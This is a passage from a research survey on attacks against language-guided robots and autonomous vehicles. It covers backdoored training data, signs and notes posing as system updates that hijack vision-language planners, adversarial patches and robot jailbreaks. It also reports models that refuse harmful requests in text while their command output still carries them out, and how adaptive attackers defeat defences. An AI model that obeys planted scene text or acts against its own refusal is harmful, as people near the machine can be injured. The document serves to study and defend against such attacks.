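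Chen's group tested two defences that act during training. One smooths the recorded paths of vehicles to remove suspicious details. Smoothing cut failed drives from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the attacker wanted the car to brake suddenly, but every drive still failed when the attacker wanted a sudden left turn. The other defence limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise. It prevented no failures against either attack, probably because the poisoned examples didn't produce unusually large changes.

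Removing a backdoor from a finished model also worked poorly. Huang's attack succeeded in 86.4% of simulated trials before any defence. After 5,000 more training steps on clean data, it still succeeded in 73.4%, while the model's success at ordinary tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. Compressing or blurring the camera images had similarly small effects. Guo's group deleted up to 10% of the network's neurons, and their attack still worked more than 90% of the time. Image compression and a defence called Semantic Shield also failed, which is unsurprising because both work on images and Guo's trigger is in the joint angles.

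Li's group tried defences borrowed from chatbots. Using a second language model to screen instructions for suspicious wording reduced their attack's success rate from 75.4% to 54.7%. Adding a protective sentence to every instruction reduced the rate to zero, but the robot then also failed all its ordinary tasks.

Watching the robot's actions looks more promising. When Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced Guo's attack on recorded robot data, an outlier detector flagged 96% to 98% of the triggered actions as abnormal. Two other tests also detected the attack, one that repeats the same input and one that looks for a shift in the overall pattern of actions. Syeda and Elmahallawy then designed backdoors that a second phrase can switch off, and the outlier detector flagged only 1% to 18% of the actions these triggered. The other two tests still detected these backdoors on the same data, but the test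 for a shift in actions missed them on a larger model in simulation. All three tests examine what the model does when the trigger is present, so they can't find a backdoor in advance unless the defender knows or guesses the trigger. They are better suited to stopping a robot that has begun to behave strangely.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Bühler and Schutera mention one case from outside the laboratory, in which text that people had planted across the web reportedly weakened the safeguards of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Their source is a post on X, which is weak evidence. The robot and driving results described here all come from researchers' own experiments. Real cases could be hard to recognize, since warehouse staff who find a dropped parcel are more likely to blame a worn gripper than a poisoned training demonstration from two years earlier.

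Poisoning supports the view that robots increasingly share the weaknesses of chatbots more strongly than any other attack described so far. VLAs learn backdoors in the same way as language models, sometimes from very few examples, and they respond even more reliably to trigger words than to trigger objects. VLA developers also share datasets and pretrained models much as language model developers do. But the 250-document result has not yet been reproduced in robots.

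The view that physical attacks are harder is most convincing for robotaxis, because outsiders can't easily write to a company's driving logs or change its labels. It is much less convincing for robots trained on shared data, where an attacker can prepare most of the attack on a computer. Physical attacks could plausibly do more harm, but this is mostly untested. The real robot arms in these studies mishandled toys and cups or stopped moving, and limits on speed or force that apply whatever the model outputs could prevent many injuries. The most dangerous outcome in any of these studies is BadDreamer's planned path towards a rider, which no car has driven.

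## Robots that take instructions in language

A backdoor works only if somebody has tampered with the training data or the model, but a robot that takes instructions in language may obey text on a sign even if both are clean. Such robots often run on the same commercial models as chatbots, so they are a good test of the claim that attacks on robots and attacks on language models are merging.

### Where the language model sits

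A vision-language model (VLM) can act as a robot's planner, writing a list of steps or picking an action for ordinary software to carry out. DriveLM, a research driving agent, takes six camera images, asks a VLM a chain of questions about the surroundings, and ends with an action such as braking. A VLM can also act as an adviser, supplying one of several signals to a driving system, as in Waymo's cars.

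A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the movement itself. OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms, expresses each small movement as seven numbers for the change in position, the rotation and the gripper. Li and colleagues explain that it divides each number's range into 256 steps and treats each step as a token, so it produces a movement much as a chatbot produces a sentence.

In all three designs, text from the scene enters through the camera. Burbano and colleagues, who developed the CHAI attack, write a VLM's output as

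$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big).$$

The vision encoder $f_v$ converts the image $I$ into vectors, the tokenizer $f_t$ does the same with the written prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ processes both together. Writing on a board in the image therefore reaches $f_l$ alongside the operator's instruction. Developers can train the model to give the operator priority, but this is only a learned preference. They can't block the image's influence on the output, because the robot needs the image to do its job.

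A conventional sign detector is less exposed, since it can only assign a sign to one of a fixed list of types. A false stop sign may stop the car, but an unfamiliar sentence on a board has no effect. For the same reason, the detector is useless when a road worker holds up a handwritten board, and Burbano's group points to videos of driverless cars struggling in this situation. In their 2026 conference talk, Burbano and colleagues asked how a machine should determine which signs are legitimate, given that it has to read some of them and that some signs move.

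### Signs against drones and cars

The attacker in CHAI can put up a sign but can't touch the machine or its software. They know the task and the developer's prompt, and can query the same VLM in advance. A second language model proposes short phrases and learns from the target's responses. An optimizer then chooses a phrase and its colours.

The group searched for one sign that works on many images, for the same reason that Athalye optimized his picture of a cat over many views. Signs designed separately for each rooftop picture had a success rate against GPT-4o of 84% on those pictures but only 48% on new ones. The general sign's success rate was 73% on the original pictures and 71% on new ones.

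The group tested GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller open model, on three tasks. A drone making an emergency landing had to choose between a safe rooftop and an unsafe one that carried the sign. DriveLM had to choose an action based on real street photographs, some of which showed pedestrians crossing. A search drone had to find a particular police car while the attacker put false markings on another car. The group also printed signs for a small robotic car whose path another robot blocked. The table shows how often each model gave the output the attacker wanted, on images the group had not used to design the sign.

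| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL made the attacker's chosen error in a third of the driving images even without a sign, so adding the sign raised the rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer errors without a sign but was easier to hijack, which the researchers attribute to its better text recognition.

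Most of these rates come from single images, including photographs taken by the robotic car's camera. The group also ran the landing task in a closed loop, in a flight simulator where the view changed as the drone moved. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but it chose the unsafe one in 92% of runs when the sign was present.

GPT-4o often identified the danger. In one test with the robotic car, it wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then concluded from the sign that proceeding was safe.

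The models did not always follow legible signs. DriveLM ignored a sign telling it to proceed past pedestrians, then obeyed the same word in different colours. In the landing task, GPT-4o followed well-chosen phrases in plain colours 25.5% of the time, a badly chosen phrase in optimized colours 6.3% of the time, and signs with both optimized 72.8% of the time. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Cruz that the team does not yet understand why appearance matters. CHAI therefore seems to be partly a prompt injection and partly an older kind of adversarial pattern.

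Only the driving signs were commands. The rooftop sign falsely described the roof as safe, and the police markings were a false label. False markings might also deceive a human searcher, so the 91% result for aerial tracking is the weakest evidence of a new kind of vulnerability.

CHAI's attacker also has to know the developer's prompt. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the prompt or having access to the model or the user's requests. It reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation, partly because the attack searches for the best place to put the text.

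### Which notes a robot obeys

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, used plain printed notes with no optimization. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three VLMs to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket. A note on the table, written to change the plan, succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day never had that effect.

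Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as one marking a default basket for fruit, never worked. Notes worded to sound authoritative, such as a fake system update or safety rule, worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had phrased the task. Both models were easier to mislead when the operator stated the sorting rule in full, apparently because the note then had a rule to replace.

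Almost all the successful attacks left a trace in the model's written reasoning, which mentioned the note in 99.9% of them. The success rate is therefore roughly the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mentions note}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{mentions note}).$$

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and followed it in 76.7% of those, or about 27% of all trials. Gemini mentioned the note more often (52.1%) but followed it in a smaller share of those trials (56.4%), so its overall rate was similar. Qwen had low rates on both measures, at 24.2% and 20.7%.

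Following such notes is sometimes reasonable. In 89% of trials, GPT-4o followed a note that the blue basket was out of use. A new warehouse worker would probably do the same and might be right to. Unlike the worker, who could ask a supervisor, the model has no way to check who wrote the note.

Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack's success rate to 0.3% on Gemini but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Software that painted over all visible text cut it to zero on every model, but a robot that has to read shelf labels can't use that defence. No robot moved in the study, and because the notes were fixed in advance, the results don't show how well these measures would withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

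### Patches against the same models

VLMs can also misinterpret patterns that contain no words. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *PhysPatch*, designed patches that cover about 1% of the picture and make a VLM report a stop sign where there is none. They had no access to the target model, so they adjusted the patch until public image encoders represented the scene much as they would a picture containing a stop sign.

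PhysPatch, an adversarial patch attack, was tested on 992 street scenes and 12 general-purpose models. Its success rate ranged from 10.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-max to 40.3% on GPT-4o, with 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4. An older method designed for image classifiers reached only 1.9% on GPT-4o, so patches made for classifiers don't automatically work on vision-language models. The best of five defences cut PhysPatch's success rate on GPT-4o to 16.8%.

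The evidence that the patch works on a street is weak. In the main tests, the group added patches to image files, designing a new patch for each image and changing no pixel by more than 16 of 256 brightness levels. A printed patch that faint would have to reproduce the surface behind it almost exactly. The group also tried printed patches in ten real scenes, but it shows only one successful example and gives no success rate. It excluded models trained specifically for driving, such as DriveLM, saying they work only in narrow settings. PhysPatch is therefore better evidence about attacks on commercial VLMs than about attacks on cars.

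### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* reports 2024 tests in which jailbreaks of a driving model and two robots often had a 100% success rate. Chatbot jailbreaks had to be adapted first, because they tended to produce tutorials instead of actions, or commands the robot didn't support. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* uses the term "policy executability" for the requirement that the model produce a plan the robot can physically carry out.

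In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) discovered a weakness that chatbots without tools don't have. A robot's language model often outputs separate fields for its spoken reply and its commands. When they told GPT-3.5 to attack somebody with a knife, it apologized and refused in the reply field but ordered the movement in the command field.

Newer models still have a version of this problem. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models for harmful help, once as a question and once as a request to mark the relevant object or person in a picture. A robot could use such a mark as a target to reach for. On requests based on robot safety rules, such as which object to place on a conveyor so that it would hit someone, the models on average refused 43.8% of the questions but only 12.7% of the requests for a mark. Claude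 Sonnet 4.6 refused most often, declining 86.0% of the questions and 39.6% of the requests for a mark.

The robot-safety part of the test had only 164 items, and about 95% of the 15,401 pairs concerned social stereotypes. Even so, the gap was in the same direction for every model and every kind of harm. On the stereotype questions, one model wrote reasoning in favor of refusing in 64.5% of cases, yet it marked somebody in more than 99%.

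Shayegani's group suspects that refusal doesn't carry over to marking because developers teach written refusal separately from marking. Their training experiments support this. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on written refusals alone, its refusal rate for marks on the robot-safety requests fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. When they included refusals to mark things, the rate rose to 68.9%, although the training data contained no robot-safety requests. This model was much better at protecting people (97.2%) than property (64.0%). In a separate test, it also refused 24.7% of harmless requests, up from 15.3% before the training.

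Language models that control software can also refuse a request in words and still carry it out, so the problem is not specific to robots. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that some models refused requests in chat but carried them out when given tools, in some settings for 66% of the requests they had refused. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that in 33.6% of cases across seven models, the model refused in writing after it had already issued a tool call.

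### Movement, time and context

A VLA that outputs only movements cannot refuse a request in words. It can respond to a dangerous request by standing still, but only if it has learned to do so in training. Developers train VLAs mainly to predict or imitate movements, and according to *HazardArena* (2026), it remains unclear whether the models' knowledge of the world reliably prevents them from making dangerous movements that are physically possible. If a model never learned to refuse, an attacker may not need to jailbreak it.

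Attacks designed for chatbots don't always work on VLAs. Li's group adapted the token search that Zou's group had used on chatbots to look for text that would make a simulated arm freeze. It succeeded in 79% of trials on OpenVLA, 7% on SpatialVLA and none on π0-fast. The group attributes such differences to how each model encodes movement. OpenVLA uses 256 simple steps, which most closely resemble a chatbot's vocabulary, while π0-fast uses a more complex code.

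Li's group also tested a printed patch on a real robot arm running π0-fast. The arm failed 42.5% of its tasks with the patch in view. It is hard to tell how many of those failures the patch caused, because a version of the same model that the group had trained for its backdoor experiments failed 40% of ordinary trials with no trigger present.

Viewing time matters more for a car than for an arm at a table. Suppose a car travels at 40 km/h and its VLM can read an attacker's sign from 40 metres away, so the sign is in range for 3.6 seconds. A detector running at 20 frames a second gets about 72 images of it, but a VLM that needs a second per answer completes only three answers. If each answer follows the sign with a probability of 82%, as GPT-4o's did in the driving test, and the answers are independent, at least one of the three will almost certainly be wrong. If the car acts only when all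 three agree, the attacker's chance of success falls to 55%. The attacker gets fewer attempts against a slow model, but each wrong answer can influence the car for longer.

Harm is also harder to recognize in a movement than in text, because the same movement can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. According to Gong and colleagues, turning safety principles into limits that a robot can measure is still an unsolved problem. An attacker can exploit this difficulty by dividing a harmful task into steps that look harmless. Zhang's group found that a robot might refuse to poison someone but agree to put the poison in the person's mouth.

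### How much applies to robotaxis

None of these studies tested a robotaxi company's own model. DriveLM is the closest to one, but in CHAI's tests it ran on a general-purpose VLM, used only cameras, and had no separate check on its decisions.

Language has a smaller role in Waymo's published design, where the VLM only supplies hints about rare scenes. A written sign could plausibly make the car stop or reroute, since the VLM is meant to prompt those responses. Making the car drive into a pedestrian should be much harder, because its lidar and radar would still detect the person and the validation layer could reject the path. This is an inference from Waymo's descriptions, and it depends on how much weight the planner gives the VLM's hints.

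Even if an attacker misled a language model in a Zoox car, a dangerous path would still have to pass the separate collision check. Tesla's network may have learned from video of human driving to respond to common road signs, but it wouldn't necessarily follow an arbitrary sentence.

Robotaxis may become more exposed to attack as they get better at understanding written instructions. A car that understands a police officer's handwritten board is more useful than one that blocks the road until a remote worker explains the board. Burbano's group argues that authentication works only among a known set of people, such as the members of a household, and would fail on a public street. They want machines to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation, but their paper offers no method.

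Most of today's warehouse robots follow routes from a fleet manager and take no instructions in language. The results apply more directly to newer robot arms that sort goods by reading labels, particularly if they use a commercial VLM as the planner.

### Instructions that spread

A robot that accepts messages from other robots can receive a malicious instruction in a message, without seeing it on a sign. Gong's group cites a study in which an attacker took over one robot in a team controlled by language models and made the whole team take coordinated unsafe actions. If each compromised robot passes the instruction to $k$ others, and each of those acts on it with probability $p$, the instruction tends to spread through the fleet when $kp$ is greater than 1. With 20 contacts per robot, that means any $p$ above 5%. Older fleets exchange fixed kinds of data, such as positions and reservations,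 so a false message can mislead them but can't give them a new goal.

Gong's group lists several other open problems. One is that many systems use one language model to monitor another, and the same malicious text may work on both. Samarakoon's group tested a mild version of this setup by having each model check its own plan in a separate query, and GPT-4o still followed the note in 4.1% of trials. Another problem is that small deviations can add up over a long task, as they did in Sun's study.

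The field also lacks shared tests. Researchers often judge defences by whether the model's text looks safe, without checking what the robot does. This is a poor measure because a model can refuse an instruction in text while the robot still carries it out.

This evidence most supports the view that robots increasingly share the weaknesses of chatbots. Robots that use a commercial VLM as their planner are open to prompt injection and jailbreaks, and an attacker can test attacks on the same model without access to the robot. The support is weaker for VLAs, since the chatbot-style search failed completely on one of the three tested, and weaker still for robotaxis that use a language model only for advice. The evidence does little to show that the harm is greater than with chatbots, because the tests ended in wrong plans, simulated landings and failed laboratory tasks. Whether a wrong plan injures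 anyone depends on the safeguards between the language model and the motors.

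## Defences that limit what a deceived machine can do

Engineers can make a model harder to deceive or limit the harm a deceived model can do. Most research concerns the first aim. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, reviewed 237 papers and found that defences rarely protect anything beyond perception, which leaves planning and control exposed. Limiting harm suits machines that move, because a car can brake for an object without recognizing it.

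### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it, and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. They look for the model settings $\theta$ that keep the error low under the worst change the attacker may make:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The model learns to resist changes of the kind and size $\varepsilon$ used in training, and may not resist others.

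Retraining a model on examples of attacks happens before the car drives, so it adds no delay on the road. Chen and colleagues' strongest attack on OpenPilot shifted the estimated distance to a nearby car by 34 metres. After they retrained the model on a mixture of random noise and three deliberate attacks, the same attack shifted the estimate by 5.8 metres, which is still more than a car's length. But random noise, which had barely affected the original model, now made cars 60 to 80 metres away appear 43 metres closer on average, near enough to cause needless braking. The group thinks the training improved short-range estimates at the expense of long-range ones. This explanation seems incomplete, because the three deliberate attacks caused errors of less than 1.5 metres at the same distance.

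Training a model on one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to another. After Chen's group trained a stop-sign detector only on sticker-style attacks, its score on pictures altered by the one-step gradient method fell from 73% to 41%.

The group also tried cleaning each picture before the model processed it. Simple filters took about 20 milliseconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 22 centimetres. Rebuilding the picture with an image generator cut the 34-metre error to 5 metres, but took one to two seconds, in which the car travels 11 to 22 metres.

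### A guarantee against small stickers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no sticker up to a stated size can change the model's answer for a particular picture. PatchCleanser, which *CertMask* (2025) treats as the leading earlier method, works by covering parts of the picture. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to road signs with 36 overlapping square masks. At least one mask hides the whole sticker, wherever it is.

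The program first classifies the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the results agree, it accepts that answer. If not, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds each of the other masks in turn. It accepts the minority answer only if that answer stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise keeps the majority answer. A wrong answer caused by the sticker can't pass this test, because one of the second masks hides the sticker.

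The proof requires the classifier to read the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations, counting single masks. Road signs often fail this test because a mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. Saxena's group could certify only 4.8% of 2,000 test pictures with an ordinarily trained network, but 60.0% after training the network on masked pictures.

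The defence lowered accuracy when there was no attack. The ordinary network without the defence read 99.2% of clean signs correctly, while the masked-trained network with the defence read 93.7%, making about eight times as many errors. Under attack, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 85.7%, but the attack targeted the undefended network and was not designed to get past the masks.

The guarantee covers one square sticker that fills up to 2.4% of the picture. If the picture is cropped tightly to a sign 75 centimetres wide, the sticker can be up to about 12 centimetres across. Eykholt's full poster far exceeds this limit. Larger masks would cover larger stickers but also hide more of the sign. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures containing several objects, reports fairly strong guarantees up to about 2% of the picture, weaker ones from 8%, and almost none at 32%.

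Saxena's group tested only digital stickers on pictures already cropped to the sign, so the certificate doesn't help if the detector misses the sign.

### Raising an alarm

An attack detector leaves the driving model unchanged and raises an alarm when the model's input looks wrong. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks whether three overlapping camera views are consistent with each other and with the previous frame. They tested it in the CARLA simulator against sound that disturbs the image stabilizer and blurs the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes, and digital changes that create ghost objects. The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each, so delay is not a problem.

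The perfect score is less reassuring because the group had trained the detector on the same three attacks it was tested on. The test was also too small to rule out frequent false alarms. There were none in 1,780 clean samples, but the true rate could still be about 0.17%, or one every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second.

Sahu's group assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that getting past it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which is plausible for two of the attacks. But the ghost objects are digital changes, and an attacker who can make them could probably optimize them against the detector and the driving model together.

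### Attackers who know the defence

A test with fixed attacks shows only that a defence stops those attacks. A real attacker who fails will look for the reason and try something else, so researchers need to test a defence against people who know how it works and design their attacks around it.

The clearest evidence comes from language models. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in a contest, and succeeded in every scenario. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a separate study in which all eight defences against planted instructions failed more than half the time once the attackers adapted. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) described testing against adaptive attackers as still limited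 for agents that browse the web. It gave its own attackers up to ten rounds of feedback from each defended agent.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that informed attackers could substantially bypass existing image defences. One defence, PAD, held up much better because it looks for features that a patch needs to work, so removing them also weakens the patch. *Beyond Pattern Matching* similarly concludes that the text defences that last tend to use signals an attacker can't easily change, such as where the text came from.

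Certified defences still work against an attacker who has read the code, because the proof covers every sticker within the size limit. A defence that depends on secrecy could fail across a whole fleet after one leak.

### A simple controller that can overrule the model

Engineers pursuing the second aim assume that the model will sometimes be wrong. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a widely used design that combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches to the simple one when danger is near.

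The monitor can use a rule as basic as keeping enough room to stop. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its brakes take half a second to bite and then slow it by 6 metres per second squared. It needs

$$13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 \text{ metres}.$$

If a stationary obstacle ahead comes within 23 metres, plus a margin, the monitor orders the brakes on, whatever path the model has planned.

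The choice of safety rule matters because one that triggers braking too late cannot prevent a collision at higher speeds. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car that kept 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front and made an emergency stop when a collision was 1.2 seconds away. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking 1.2 seconds before it would hit a stationary object can stop in time only if it is travelling below 14.4 metres per second (2 × 6 × 1.2), or about 52 km/h, even if the brakes act instantly.

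The monitor also needs its own way of finding obstacles. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a geometric program that groups lidar points into obstacles without classifying them. They cite a fatal crash in which the perception system ignored a pedestrian because it kept changing its classification of her. Because the program contains no trained model, they could work out which obstacles it always finds. To be certain of detection, an obstacle at distance $x$ must be at least $kx + b$ tall, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the program's settings.

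This condition limits the car's speed. If the program is guaranteed to detect a low obstacle only within 23 metres, the car in the example must not exceed 50 km/h. A hiding pattern that deceives the learned detector doesn't affect the guarantee, because the geometric program doesn't use that detector.

### When the distance is wrong

The stopping rule fails if an attacker corrupts the distance it uses, even when the car applies the rule as designed. Suppose an attack makes every obstacle appear 20% further away. The car, travelling at 50 km/h, then brakes when the obstacle seems to be 23 metres away but is actually 19.2 metres away, and hits it at about 24 km/h.

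Ganiuly's group tested this kind of failure by feeding false objects and distances to the two rules. On a motorway, hiding the car in front for more than 0.4 seconds led to a collision in 27.3% of runs. When the car reappeared, the emergency-braking rule treated it as new, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A phantom obstacle caused emergency braking in 41.8% of runs.

Simple changes to the controller helped. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut needless emergency stops by 63.7%. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut motorway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4%, though it also made journeys 6.8% longer. However, the group inserted the errors directly into the simulation and didn't redesign them to defeat the new rules. An attacker who could hold a phantom obstacle in place for four frames would get past the three-frame rule.

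A separate lidar program avoids errors in the learned detector but still depends on the lidar. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states that its guarantee assumes uncorrupted sensor signals. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary, although it still holds if they are moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

In the 2026 design, a more convenient safety layer can also give an attacker more options. The older design treated every visible obstacle as if it were in the car's path and could respond only with a full stop. The newer one uses the learned model's lane detection to ignore obstacles in distant lanes and only slow down for those in the next lane. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error alone makes the system fail, $f_2$ the same for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane error also misleads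 the safety layer. When both errors occur, the chance of failure is $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ without a safety layer, $f_1$ with the older one, and $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ with the newer one. If all three values are 0.5, the chances are 75%, 50% and 62.5%. The paper accepts the increase over the older design because it falls outside the guarantee. The two errors may rarely occur together by accident, but an attacker could put a dirty road patch and a disguised obstacle in the same place.

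Caution can stop a vehicle from finishing its route even when nobody is attacking it. One of the two driving programs that Sahu and colleagues tested has a safety controller, which limited the damage from occasional blurred frames. But without any attack, the program stopped so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. When every frame was blurred, it completed only 9%.

### Permitted movements in a warehouse

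A control barrier function is a more flexible form of the same idea. It gives each situation a score $B$, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. The robot may take only actions that keep the score from falling too fast:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -\alpha B.$$

As $B$ approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

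For example, suppose a robot must stay at least 0.7 metres from people. Let $B$ be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.7, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. At 2.2 metres, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. At 1.2 metres it may approach at up to 0.5, and at 0.7 it may not come any closer, though it can still turn or back away. A practical version must also allow for the time the robot needs to slow down.

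Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, used this method on three types of wheeled robot. At each step, the robot predicts where different combinations of speed and turning rate would lead, checking up to 35 at the highest speed setting. It discards any with an unsafe score and picks the remaining one that best suits its task. In tests with walking pedestrians and speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second, the robots had no collisions and kept at least 0.7 metres away. In a pick-and-place test with four robots, detours around two pedestrians lengthened the average path only from 17.9 to 19.5 metres.

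This is a good test record but not a proof, because neural networks both computed the score and predicted the robots' motion. More importantly for security, a motion-capture system located the people and sent their positions to the robots. A working warehouse would normally rely on the robots' own cameras and lidar, which an attacker can target. If an attack made a person appear half a metre further away than they were, the robot could come within 20 centimetres of them while still following its rule.

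The rule therefore needs at least one measurement that the attacker hasn't corrupted, for instance from a second type of sensor or a lidar that checks its own pulses. In a warehouse, the safety-rated laser scanner can provide this measurement. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes another approach, a flight-control filter designed to guarantee safety even under severe sensor spoofing.

### Stopping and asking for help

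A safe stop is the usual last resort, and an attacker can trigger one by making the car uncertain. Sahu's group suggests that a car could halt when their detector raises an alarm. An attacker could then stop the car by setting off the alarm, without deceiving the driving model, and a more sensitive detector would make this easier.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) points out that a safe stop relies on other road users being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. It collects cases in which such stops accidentally caused problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In 2024, several in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

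Slowing down first is harder to abuse. With the braking figures used above, a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h, compared with 23 metres from 50 km/h, and a false alarm delays it by only a few seconds.

Tandon's group wants cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and road workers, so that the cars stop less often in places where they cause trouble. This would help in an emergency, but a car that obeys an officer's hand signals might also obey someone dressed as an officer, which is the same difficulty as with written signs.

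Remote staff can resolve some of these situations. They only advise the car, which fits the industry's standard definition of remote assistance, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). So an intruder who sends bad advice still has to get past the car's own collision checks, which might not be the case if remote staff steered the car directly.

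Many adversarial patterns also don't fool people. But remote staff depend on the car's sensors, so blinding a camera blinds them too, and false roadworks could deceive them as easily as the car. They are also too slow to prevent a collision two seconds away. They are most useful once the car has stopped, but requests can quickly overwhelm them, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

### Physical limits and text filters

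Chatbot companies rely mainly on refusal training and filters that examine requests and answers. Refusal training, like adversarial training, teaches the model from examples, so the model may fail on requests unlike them. A filter resembles an attack detector and is often another language model with similar weaknesses.

Chatbots lack a good equivalent of the stopping-distance rule. A short program can check whether a robot is 0.7 metres from a person or whether a car has room to stop, regardless of anyone's intentions. No such formula identifies harmful text, because a sentence about which cleaning products react dangerously can be a safety warning or part of the instructions for hurting someone, depending on who asks and why.

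The contrast with robots is smaller for language models that act as agents. Ordinary software can block any payment above a fixed sum or stop an agent from sending files outside a company, however persuasive the planted instruction is. Like a robot's speed limit, these limits work because they apply to the action regardless of why the model chose it.

Physical safety rules also don't prevent many harms. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) deals with attacks that send a language-controlled robot on the wrong mission without breaking any safety rule. For example, a robot carrying a stolen parcel to the wrong exit may keep a safe distance from everyone on the way. The paper's defence accepts a mission only if it has a valid signature, and refuses to act if the checking software fails. A few emergency actions, such as stopping or asking for help, are approved in advance, so a fault in the checker need not prevent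 them. The paper acknowledges that these refusals can make the robot less available, and an attacker could presumably halt its work by disrupting the network.

This evidence supports the view that physical systems are easier to protect, but mainly against collisions and mainly in warehouses. A warehouse robot moves slowly, can usually stop without endangering anyone, and can carry a scanner that is independent of its learned models. A robotaxi benefits less, because the formal guarantees described here exclude pedestrians who step into the road and because stopping can itself cause harm. None of these studies tested an override controller against an attacker who was corrupting its sensors and knew its rules. Image models themselves seem little easier to protect from deception than language models, except that they can be certified against small stickers.

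## Standards, safety cases and approval of vehicles and warehouse robots

Most of the standards and laws for judging whether a machine is safe enough to use deal with broken parts, weaknesses that show up by accident, or intruders in the electronics. A poster that hides a pedestrian from a camera model is hard to fit into these categories, because the camera records the scene correctly, the computer runs its program without a fault, and nobody has entered the network.

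### Faults, weaknesses and intruders

Carmakers combine several standards. Most are voluntary, but approval authorities often treat them as good practice. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN work on vehicle rules, lists most of the editions below among the references a UN group was using in April 2026.

| Standard | Edition | Main concern | Does it cover a printed pattern that deceives a model? |
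|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | No, because nothing is faulty |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards when nothing is faulty | It covers the weakness but not the attacker |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Cybersecurity | It can, if the company includes the pattern as a threat |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Errors of AI models in vehicles | Partly, through robustness and data quality |
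| UL 4600 | 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products | It can, but it sets no test |

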